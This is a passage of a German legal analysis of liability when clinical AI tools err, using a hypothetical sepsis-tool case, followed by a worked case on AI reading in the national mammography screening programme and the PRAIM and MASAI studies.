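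| The record lacks an essential measure that belonged in it | That nobody took the measure | Without an entry, the physician would have to prove an examination |
| Gross error | That the error caused the injury, if it was generally capable of doing so | Possible, because the physician ignored clear warning signs |
| The physician failed to obtain a necessary finding | Causation, under two further conditions | Probably met |

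A gross error is a clear breach of established medical rules that is objectively incomprehensible because a physician simply must not make it. The judges decide whether an error is gross based on the expert's opinion. The physician in this case would argue that trusting a certified tool was wrong but understandable. If the court agrees, the error is ordinary and the burden of proof stays with the patient.

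She can then rely on the missing finding, because failing to obtain it does not itself have to be a gross error. The physician should have ordered a new lactate test. The two further conditions are that the test would probably have shown something that called for action, and that failing to act on that result would have been a gross error. The courts take "probably" to mean a probability above 50%. She meets both conditions if the expert thinks it 80% likely that her lactate was already high and says that no physician could have ignored such a value.

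The hospital must then prove that she would have lost the leg anyway. The expert's remaining 40% does not prove that, so the hospital owes her the full €500,000. Without the shift in the burden of proof, she would receive nothing. The presumption fails only if it is extremely unlikely that earlier treatment would have helped.

The rule on missing records covers the patient record, so it does not apply merely because the hospital has deleted the tool's log. It can apply if the physician took an essential step, such as examining the patient in response to an alarm, but did not record it.

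### Whether a wrong output is a fully controllable risk

The first presumption in the table covers dangers from the hospital's own sphere that it can rule out with proper care, such as contaminated injections or a failing device. In the 1977 case of the faulty anaesthesia machine, the Federal Court of Justice required the hospital to prove that the defect was not its fault. If a wrong AI output counts as such a danger, the patient no longer has to show what the physician or hospital did wrong.

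The woman hardly needs this presumption, because the physician's error is clear. The presumption would matter if the physician had examined her, found nothing alarming and reasonably relied on the tool for the rest.

A patient's lawyer would point out that the hospital selects the tool, connects it to the laboratory, sets the threshold, installs updates and can switch it off. The patient can do none of this and usually does not know that the tool exists. German law also normally leaves the burden of proof with patients mainly because their bodies react unpredictably, but here the mistake arises in a machine.

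The hospital would reply that a sepsis tool that works properly still misses one case in five, because sepsis looks different from one patient to the next. It would also argue that it cannot fully control a model whose calculations even the manufacturer cannot follow. If every wrong output led to a presumption of error, hospitals would come close to liability without fault, and some would leave useful tools switched off.

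Whether the presumption applies should depend on why the output was wrong. It should apply if the software treated a missing value as normal, because that is a technical fault, like a sticking valve. It should not apply if the software missed a case within the error rate stated in its instructions, which is closer to an inconclusive blood test. The patient cannot tell these errors apart without the logs. German procedural law requires a party to explain facts that only that party can know, so courts can ask the hospital to show what happened in the software.

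Even where the presumption applies, the hospital can rebut it, for example by proving that it tested the update and that nobody could have found the fault. This hospital cannot do so because the manufacturer's warning was in its inbox.

### Whether the hospital answers for software as for an assistant

If a junior physician had misread the woman's values, the hospital would have been liable under section 278 even if its management had done everything right. Some lawyers want to apply the section by analogy to autonomous software. They argue that a hospital should not escape liability for the same mistake by replacing a person with a program, and that it benefits from the program's work as it would from an employee's.

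Most German lawyers reject applying section 278 to programs by analogy, because the section refers to persons and requires their fault, and a program cannot be at fault. A supporter can answer that German law measures negligence objectively, so a court could ask whether a human who produced the same output would have been careless. But a program makes different mistakes from a person. It may miss an obvious case and recognise one that no specialist would have spotted. A human standard would make the hospital liable for the missed case and give it no credit for the one the program recognised.

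Courts can also hold users responsible for software without calling it an assistant. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel ruled on an online portal that had published false information because of the software it used to collect official company notices. Ritter (2025) explains to Berlin hospitals in *KI im Krankenhaus* that the court treated the operator as directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software. The operator could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the process was fully automated or that its terms of use warned of possible errors. The case was about stopping a publication, which requires no fault, so it does not decide when a hospital owes damages. But it makes it unlikely that a German court would accept blaming the software as a defence.

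A milder analogy, to section 831, would make the hospital liable for the software's mistakes unless it proved that it had selected, tested and monitored the tool carefully. This would match deployers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act and put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. The arguments for this analogy are stronger than those for the other, but no court appears to have adopted it for clinical AI in a published judgment.

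### The claim against the manufacturer

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Member states had to transpose it by 9 December 2026. Germany did so with a new Product Liability Act, its first full reform of this law since 1989. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dates the Bundestag's vote to 8 October, and the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the Act had passed. The Act applies from 9 December 2026, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

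The section numbers below are from the Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The directive largely fixes the content of these rules, so the Bundestag had little room to change them.

Under section 23, the 1989 Act still applies to products that came onto the market by 8 December 2026. Many sepsis tools now in use therefore remain under that Act, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software without a physical carrier. The woman's hospital bought a new product in 2028, so the new Act applies to her claim.

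**Software as a product.** Section 2 covers all software, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. If the sepsis tool contains a model from another company and that model causes the defect, both companies are liable to the patient. The model's supplier can avoid liability if the defect comes from the tool maker's design or from the instructions the tool maker gave.

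Under sections 3 and 6, a hospital also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product and puts it into service in the course of business, even without selling it. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2001 in *Veedfald* (C-203/99), where a Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney with a flushing fluid from a hospital pharmacy. Public funding did not protect the hospital's operator from liability. A university hospital that builds its own sepsis model may therefore be liable for it without fault, even if it avoids the AI Act's high-risk duties. A hospital is also liable as a manufacturer under section 5 if it substantially modifies a bought tool without the original manufacturer's consent and then puts it back into service.

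**Defect.** A product is defective under section 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The court considers, among other things, the product's design and instructions, its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the safety rules that apply to it. If the product is meant to prevent harm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. The woman could argue that a sepsis tool fails in its only purpose when it misses sepsis, but that would not be enough by itself if the instructions openly state that the tool misses one case in five, because failure is only one of the circumstances the court weighs. However, people are entitled to expect that a tool will not show a green tick when it has no current lactate value.

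Under sections 8 and 9, as long as the manufacturer controls the software, it remains responsible for faults in later updates and for failing to provide an update needed for safety, even if the tool was sound when it left the company. It can still plead that nobody could have detected the fault given the state of science and technology at the time, but a simple test with missing values would have revealed this one. Releasing a better version later does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

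**Disclosure.** Once she has sued, the woman can ask the court under section 19 to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. She must present facts and evidence that make her claim plausible. According to the Bundesregierung, this normally requires concrete indications and a certain probability. Her record and the time of the update should be enough. The order can cover documents the manufacturer must first compile from its data, such as a list of all patients whose missing values the update affected. Van Hövell expects courts may also demand safety files or source code. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence it needs for its defence, which may include her medical records.

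**Presumptions.** Section 20 then makes the proof easier. The court presumes a defect in three cases:

- the manufacturer does not disclose evidence despite a court order;
- the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court also presumes causation. Late treatment and the resulting loss of a limb are typical of a sepsis tool that wrongly signals low risk. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that a defect, causation or both are likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. If causation is 60% probable, the woman might succeed on that point against the manufacturer even if the presumptions in medical law did not help her.

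The second case gives the AI Act an indirect role in compensation. If the screen does not show that values are missing, so that physicians cannot interpret it correctly, the design probably breaches Article 14, and the patient can use that breach to establish the presumption of a defect. According to the government's explanatory notes, the presumption can also apply to a product that lacks a required function for recording its use. This would cover a sepsis tool that keeps no logs despite Article 12. In a chapter of the volume on the directive by Danda, Gsell and colleagues, Ebers asks whether the directive enables follow-on claims, in which patients rely on a breach of AI law. If the reform of device law removes devices from most of the AI Act, patients will lose this route for Articles 12 and 14, though they can still rely on the safety requirements of the MDR.

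The manufacturer will first argue that the physician should have examined the patient. Under section 14(2), another person's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. She can demand the full €500,000 from the manufacturer, the hospital or the physician, but receives it only once. They then divide the loss according to how far each caused it. If a court put 50% on the hospital and physician and 50% on the manufacturer, and the hospital had paid everything, it could recover €250,000 from the manufacturer.

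BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation for device companies, describes the end of the liability ceiling. The ceiling was €85 million for all injuries from the same defect, and 170 cases like this one would have reached it. Software was more likely to reach it than most devices, because a single faulty update can spread to hundreds of hospitals overnight.

Claims under the Act become time-barred three years after the patient knew or should have known of the defect, the damage and the liable party. They expire altogether ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury appeared too late for the patient to sue within ten. Ordinary tort law, which requires fault, also applies. It obliges manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and warn of dangers.

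### Whether a breach of the AI Act is itself a ground for damages

Section 823(2) BGB grants damages to anyone injured by a breach of a law intended to protect them. The woman could argue that the manufacturer's green tick breached Article 14 of the AI Act, and that the hospital breached Article 26 by not informing night staff. Ritter classes physicians who work with such a system as users rather than deployers, so her claim under Article 26 would be against the hospital only.

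The wording of Article 14 supports the patient, since human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health. Medical device law also has a close precedent. The French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and patients sued the German notified body that had certified its quality system. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that the notified body's duties were meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for damages to national law. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a breach of those duties can give rise to a claim under section 823(2).

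The main counterargument is that the AI Act relies on authorities and fines for enforcement and contains no right to damages. The Commission planned a separate directive on damages, which suggests that it did not expect the Act to provide a basis for such claims. Article 26 is also vague. A hospital can hardly predict what a court will regard as "necessary support", and judges may hesitate to base individual claims on such a term.

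The precedent makes a claim based on Article 14 likely to succeed in principle. The case for Article 26(2) is weaker but still good, because the overseers protect the hospital's own patients. German courts have not yet decided either point. Section 823(2) would add little for inpatients, who already have a contract claim against the hospital and a no-fault claim against the manufacturer. It would matter more to someone injured by a deployer with whom they have no contract, but that person would still have to prove that better oversight would have prevented the injury.

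The separate law was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI output. One of the relevant breaches was a design that did not allow effective oversight under Article 14. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. The withdrawal made little difference to claims against the physician by patients like this woman, because Recital 15 of the proposal excluded injuries that a person had caused after merely taking an AI system's advice into account.

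### Whether oversight puts the blame on the wrong person

A common objection to human oversight is that it makes the physician take the blame for errors nobody could have spotted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash. The physician's name is on the decision, even though the manufacturer designs the tool and the hospital decides how many patients one physician covers at night.

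In theory, German law largely avoids this result, because physicians are liable only for fault. If the screen had shown a plausible but false lactate value and the physician had examined the woman carefully, her claim against the physician would probably fail, but her claim against the manufacturer would remain.

The objection is stronger in practice. Once the expert knows that the patient had sepsis, the warning signs look clearer than they did at one in the morning. The experiments on automation bias also show that experienced specialists overlook errors they would have caught without the tool. A court that asks only whether the error was visible will find against many physicians who behaved as most of their colleagues would have. Courts should also ask how the screen presented the output and how much time the physician had. Neither point excuses the physician in this case, who ignored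 what the nurse reported.

Criminal liability is a greater concern for employed physicians than financial liability. Under German employment law, the hospital bears the loss if its employee was only slightly negligent and shares it in cases of ordinary negligence. A grossly negligent employee usually has to pay, but a gross error in treatment is not automatically gross negligence, which also depends on personal blame. Liability insurance covers most of the rest. Van Hövell advises practices to clear the use of new AI systems with their insurer beforehand. Germany punishes individuals, not companies, for negligent bodily injury, and insurance does not protect a physician from a criminal sentence.

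The reply to the objection is that responsibility needs an identifiable person. A patient who has lost a leg wants someone to explain what happened, and a physician who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it. If everyone could blame the software, each would have less reason to check its output. The Medical Assembly's demand that a physician approve every decision rests partly on this idea. Van Hövell also gives the treating physician sole authority over the final decision and bases this partly on Article 14, although that article does not mention physicians.

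The reply justifies requiring someone to answer for the decision, but it does not show that this person must also pay for failures elsewhere, or that one person is enough. Ritter assigns overall responsibility for AI in a hospital to its management, which must know what systems the hospital runs and organise their supervision. Managers who ignore the matter cannot rely on the rule that protects business decisions made on adequate information. They owe this duty to the hospital company and not directly to the patient, but it means that the physician on night duty need not be the only identifiable person responsible.

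There may be no defect and no fault if an AI tool misses a case within its stated error rate, the hospital is well run and the physician has examined the patient carefully. The patient then receives no compensation under these rules, as when a careful physician makes an unavoidable mistake without AI. A compensation fund or no-fault liability for hospitals would cover such losses, but German law provides neither for clinical AI.

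### Three causes compared

In the woman's case all three causes came together. The table treats each as if it were the only one.

| | Faulty product | Poor organisation | Careless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An update treats missing lactate values as normal | Nobody forwards the manufacturer's warning to the wards | The physician trusts the green tick and does not examine the patient |
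| Main defendant | Manufacturer | Hospital | Hospital and physician |
| Legal basis | Product Liability Act; also section 823(1) BGB if at fault | Section 280 and section 823(1) BGB; possibly section 823(2) with Article 26 AI Act | Hospital: sections 280 and 278 BGB; physician: section 823(1) BGB |
| What the patient must prove | Defect, injury and causation, but no fault | A failure in organisation, injury and causation | Error in treatment, injury and causation |
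| Help with the proof | Disclosure; presumptions of defect and causation | Presumption of error for fully controllable risks | Presumptions for missing records, gross errors and findings not obtained |
| Most promising defence | Nobody could have detected the fault at the time | The hospital tested the tool and informed its staff | A careful specialist would have decided the same way |
| Who usually bears the loss | Manufacturer or its insurer | Hospital or its insurer | Hospital or its insurer; the physician mainly after gross negligence |

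## A worked case: AI in the German mammography screening programme

In breast cancer screening, German law fixes how many physicians read each mammogram, how much experience they need and what happens when they disagree. These rules leave much less room for argument about a physician's duty to check an AI tool's output than the general rules that apply on a hospital ward.

Germany introduced the programme in stages from 2005. Women aged 50 to 75 can have an X-ray of both breasts every two years. According to *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), the programme helps reduce deaths from breast cancer by about 20% to 30%. In 2021, screening found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women and gave 35 a false alarm.

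### Two readers and a conference

A radiographer takes two images of each breast. Section 16 of the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) cancer screening directive, *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), then requires two physicians to read the images independently. Neither may know the other's finding, and they must work at different times or in different places. If their findings differ, they settle the result in a consensus conference with the physician who heads the screening unit and is responsible for the outcome. In practice, units hold a conference whenever either reader finds something suspicious. If the suspicion remains, the unit calls the woman back for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

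Double reading helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. If each misses 20 of 100 visible cancers and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4. Even with double reading, the programme found only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026). The rest were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result.

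The directive also requires each reader to assess the images of at least 5,000 women a year, or 3,000 under supervision in special cases. Readers normally take a yearly test on a set of past cases, and those who twice show serious deficiencies lose their permission to read. Every six months, all readers receive their own rates of false alarms and missed findings. Few hospitals have comparable figures on the physicians who oversee their AI tools.

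### Three layers of rules

The directive determines what the statutory insurers pay for. Under it, only physicians may read the mammograms, make the final assessment and decide on further tests. The details are in Annex 9.2 of the insurance physicians' framework agreement. The version from KVSH (2023), the association of insurance physicians in Schleswig-Holstein, has separate sections on the qualifications physicians need to read mammograms, perform ultrasound and take biopsies.

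The Radiation Protection Act adds stricter rules because screening exposes mostly healthy women to X-rays. Under section 83, the benefit must outweigh the radiation risk, and a physician with expertise in radiation protection must decide that the exposure is justified. Section 84 prohibits X-ray screening for diseases such as cancer unless the federal environment ministry permits it by ordinance, taking account of a scientific assessment by the Federal Office for Radiation Protection.

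Section 7 of the Bundesumweltministerium's *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018) requires two qualified people to read breast cancer screening images independently. If either finds something that needs further tests, both make the final assessment with a third. All three must be physicians with expertise in radiation protection, so software cannot be one of them.

The same ordinance makes an exception for one decision otherwise reserved for physicians. Within the programme, the decision that an X-ray is justified counts as made if the woman meets the criteria for age and time since her last X-ray. German law has therefore already replaced one individual medical decision with fixed criteria, in a setting with close quality control.

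The ordinance also implements EU radiation protection law, which requires special justification for X-raying people without symptoms. A software manufacturer would therefore find it harder to challenge double reading as a national trade barrier than to challenge the general German rule on X-ray reports. But EU law does not require two readers, so Germany could change the double-reading rule.

### What PRAIM found in Germany

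*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which tested AI inside the programme. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could choose between their usual software and an AI-supported viewer from the Berlin company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 formed the control group.

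The viewer tagged examinations "normal" if the AI rated them clearly unsuspicious, which was 56.7% of the total. A "safety net" applied to examinations that the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the viewer raised an alert, marked the area in question and prompted a second look.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. These made up 12% of all cancers found in the AI group, although the other reader might have found some of them anyway. If any of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, that would become clear only later, when the woman developed symptoms or came to her next screening.

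After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI and used it more often for easy cases. The AI rated 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Before adjustment, the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

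That model took account of which radiologists read the images and how the AI rated them. Several checks gave similar results, and a check with a sham intervention showed almost no effect. This makes a large distortion unlikely, but only random assignment could rule out the possibility that something the data did not record also influenced the radiologists' choices.

Detecting more cancers is also not necessarily a benefit. Of the additional cancers, one per 1,000 women, about 60% were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance. The published comparison covers detection and recalls but not interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it does not show whether fewer dangerous tumours were missed with AI. Vara employees co-authored the study.

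The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less attentive. In the AI group, they took a median of 16 seconds to read a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. They found a cancer in one of about 7,700 tagged examinations, compared with one in 4,300 in the control group, where they could not see the tag. Automation bias could explain this, but so could the radiologists' preference for using AI on easy cases. The numbers are also small, with 20 such cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group.

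### What MASAI adds

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women to the two groups at random, which avoids the problem of choice. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists also saw the software's findings. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations in this group had a single reader. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

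*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the results for 105,915 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. The reading workload fell by 44.2%, and false alarms did not increase significantly.

The latest results cover interval cancers, which are a better test than the detection rate because that rate also rises when a program finds harmless tumours. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading, and the result supports this. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

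Germany cannot assume that it would get the same results. In MASAI's interim analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, radiologists recalled about 2% of women, whereas the German programme recalls 4.2%, so its radiologists apply a different threshold for suspicion. A British study of Google's software also shows why local tests matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when the team ran the software at 12 sites, the new images differed so much from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the software's threshold.

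### Three ways to use the software

In principle, the AI Act permits all three arrangements in the table, because Article 14 does not require two people to confirm a medical finding.

| Arrangement | AI Act | German law today | What would have to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an aid to two readers | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing | PRAIM: more cancers found, but no random assignment |
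| AI in place of the second reader | Allowed | Not allowed in screening | Directive, Annex 9.2 and section 7 of the ordinance | MASAI: good for a version that keeps two readers for high-risk images |
| AI alone for low-risk images | Allowed if supervision of the system is enough for the risk | Not allowed | The same rules, and the general rules that reserve diagnosis for physicians | Mainly simulations |

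For software that first goes on sale from August 2028, the practice that runs a screening unit will normally be the deployer, so the manufacturer's instructions will limit how it can use the software. Eisemann and colleagues describe Vara's program as sorting examinations to assist radiologists. A unit that let the program issue normal results on its own would be using it for a different purpose.

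**AI as an aid to two readers.** Both physicians may use the same program, because section 16 of the directive only requires that neither knows the other's finding. But using the same software can lead them to make the same mistakes more often. Suppose each reader misses 20 of 100 cancers. If their mistakes are independent, about 4 cancers are missed by both. Now suppose 10 of each reader's 20 misses are the same cancers, because the AI tagged them as normal and both readers trusted the tag. If their other mistakes are independent, about 11 cancers are missed by both.

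A unit can reduce this risk by giving the AI to only one reader, as happened for 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group. It can also show the AI's opinion only after the physician's own reading, as the safety net did. Germany already requires this order for lung cancer screening. Under section 5 of the *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2024), a radiologist must read the CT scan first without detection software and then with it. A "normal" tag that appears before the reading would probably not comply with that rule, but the breast cancer ordinance has no equivalent.

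The software can also act as a third reader that sends additional cases to the consensus conference. This is compatible with current law because two physicians still read every image. Lehnen and colleagues tested it at six sites of one German screening unit in 2023 and 2024. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a detection rate of 0.75% with the software, compared with 0.68% for two readers alone. The third reader also led to more conferences and more recalls, so it does not help with a shortage of radiologists.

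General medical law would not prevent AI from replacing the second reader, since a physician would still make the diagnosis, but the special rules for screening require two physicians. It is disputable whether all of these rules would have to change. Under section 1(3) of the ordinance, its requirements count as met if the screening follows the G-BA's directive in its current version. A supporter of reform could therefore argue that the G-BA need only amend section 16 of the directive, because screening that followed the amended directive would also count as meeting the ordinance's requirements.

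That reading fits the wording, but it would let a committee responsible for insurance benefits lower the standard of radiation protection without the assessment section 84 provides for. Amending both would be safer. The parties to the framework agreement would also have to adapt Annex 9.2.

Lung cancer screening is a useful precedent for such a reform. A second physician reads the scan only if the first, after using the software, finds something that needs follow-up, so German law already accepts a reading by one physician with software when the scan is normal. The comparison is limited because that physician must first read the scan without the software, whereas single readers in MASAI read with AI support.

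This difference also matters for how Germany would write a new rule. MASAI supports having a single reader work with AI, with two readers for high-risk images, but it did not directly test software as an independent second reader. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study is better evidence for that use. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers in that study as two radiologists did (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). However, two radiologists still read every image, so the study did not show how a radiologist behaves when no colleague reads the same images.

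Current law thus prohibits the arrangement supported by MASAI, a large randomised trial, while allowing the one that PRAIM tested without randomisation. The case for reform will get stronger as the workload grows. The Bundesumweltministerium expects the number of examinations to rise from about 3.5 million to 4.1 million a year if women can take part from the age of 45, according to its draft *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*. With two readers per examination, there would be 8.2 million readings a year, which a reduction as large as MASAI's would cut to about 4.6 million.

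The rules are looser outside screening. QuaMaDi, a programme in Schleswig-Holstein for women with a suspected tumour, a raised risk or previous breast cancer, has long relied on two independent radiologists, according to the statutory insurer AOK (2025). Radiologists there may now use AI. Under KVSH's *Kurzanleitung Optemis Radiologen* (2025), they must document its use and receive a flat fee for each case. Sections 84 and 7 do not prevent this use of AI, because they cover only the screening of people without symptoms.

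**AI alone for low-risk images.** Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with the PRAIM data by treating the AI's "normal" tag as the final result. The detection rate was 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists also read the tagged images. Recalls fell by 15%.

Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations, or one in about 5,800. If these shares held nationwide, at 3.5 million examinations a year, leaving the tagged images unread would mean missing roughly 340 cancers that radiologists now find and avoiding roughly 23,000 recalls, nearly all of them false alarms. At PRAIM's average reading time of 39 seconds per tagged image, it would also save about 43,000 hours of reading, or about 126 hours for each missed cancer.

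Those hours could go to something better, such as faster follow-up tests. But most of the gain in PRAIM did not depend on leaving images unread, so a programme could keep the safety net and still have a physician look at every image. The simulation also does not show how radiologists would perform if they saw only the more difficult images. ScreenTrustCAD found AI alone no worse than two radiologists at detecting cancer, but radiologists read those images too. Germany could not responsibly leave low-risk images to AI alone without first seeing the results of a trial in which no physician reads them.

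The legal changes would also go further. Radiation protection law reserves the use of radiation for physicians and counts reading an X-ray as part of that use. An ordinance on screening could not relax the statutes that reserve medical treatment for physicians, so Parliament would probably have to change the law.

An automatic normal result is also likely to be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, since it can delay cancer treatment by two years if it is wrong. Explicit consent is more realistic here than in an emergency department because screening is voluntary and seldom urgent. If a woman refuses consent, the unit could have physicians read her mammogram instead without making her wait much longer.

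### What the responsible bodies have decided

As of late 2026, none of the responsible German bodies appears to have allowed software to replace a reader. The Federal Office for Radiation Protection must check at least every five years whether new research requires reassessing an approved screening examination. In its July 2025 review, it saw no need for a comprehensive reassessment of breast screening. The review's main text does not discuss AI.

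How the office would have to assess AI is disputed. Since May 2025, an administrative regulation has let the environment ministry ask the office to review individual questions about an approved examination, including how physicians read the images. Changes to the examination procedure itself still need a full assessment. The impartial members of the G-BA (2025) criticised the shorter route that August, because reading and quality assurance directly affect the balance between benefit and harm.

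In November, the impartial members of the G-BA (2025) applied this to AI, citing the addition of automated AI to double reading as an example of a technical development with far-reaching importance for physicians' work. They expected the ministry to consider it and to have it fully assessed if a preliminary examination was positive.

Where software replaces a physician, the committee members have a better argument than supporters of the shorter route, who can point out that the regulation expressly mentions reading and that AI does not change the X-ray dose. If the new arrangement found fewer cancers, women would receive the same radiation for less benefit, and section 83 makes the balance between radiation and benefit decisive. The law does not require a prior assessment where two physicians still read every image.

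So far, the ministry has responded to the staff shortage by proposing to let experienced medical assistants take the X-rays under a physician's remote supervision. Its draft left double reading unchanged. According to G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Einleitung des Bewertungsverfahrens* (2026), women from the age of 45 have been eligible under radiation protection law since March 2026, but the committee still had to decide whether the insurers would pay.

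The committee planned that decision for 15 October 2026. The draft, G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), would lower the age limit no earlier than August 2027. It does not mention AI and leaves section 16 unchanged.

The Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie coordinates and monitors the screening programme for the insurance physicians and insurers. Three of its regional reference centres took part in PRAIM, but this did not change any rule. The centres would be well placed to supervise AI because they already monitor image quality and train the readers.

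A reform would probably take years. The G-BA opened its review of the age limits in March 2021, and the change to the lower limit will take effect more than six years later at the earliest. At that pace, a reform of the double-reading requirement that began in early 2027 would apply from mid-2033, when the software versions that PRAIM and MASAI tested would be more than ten years old.
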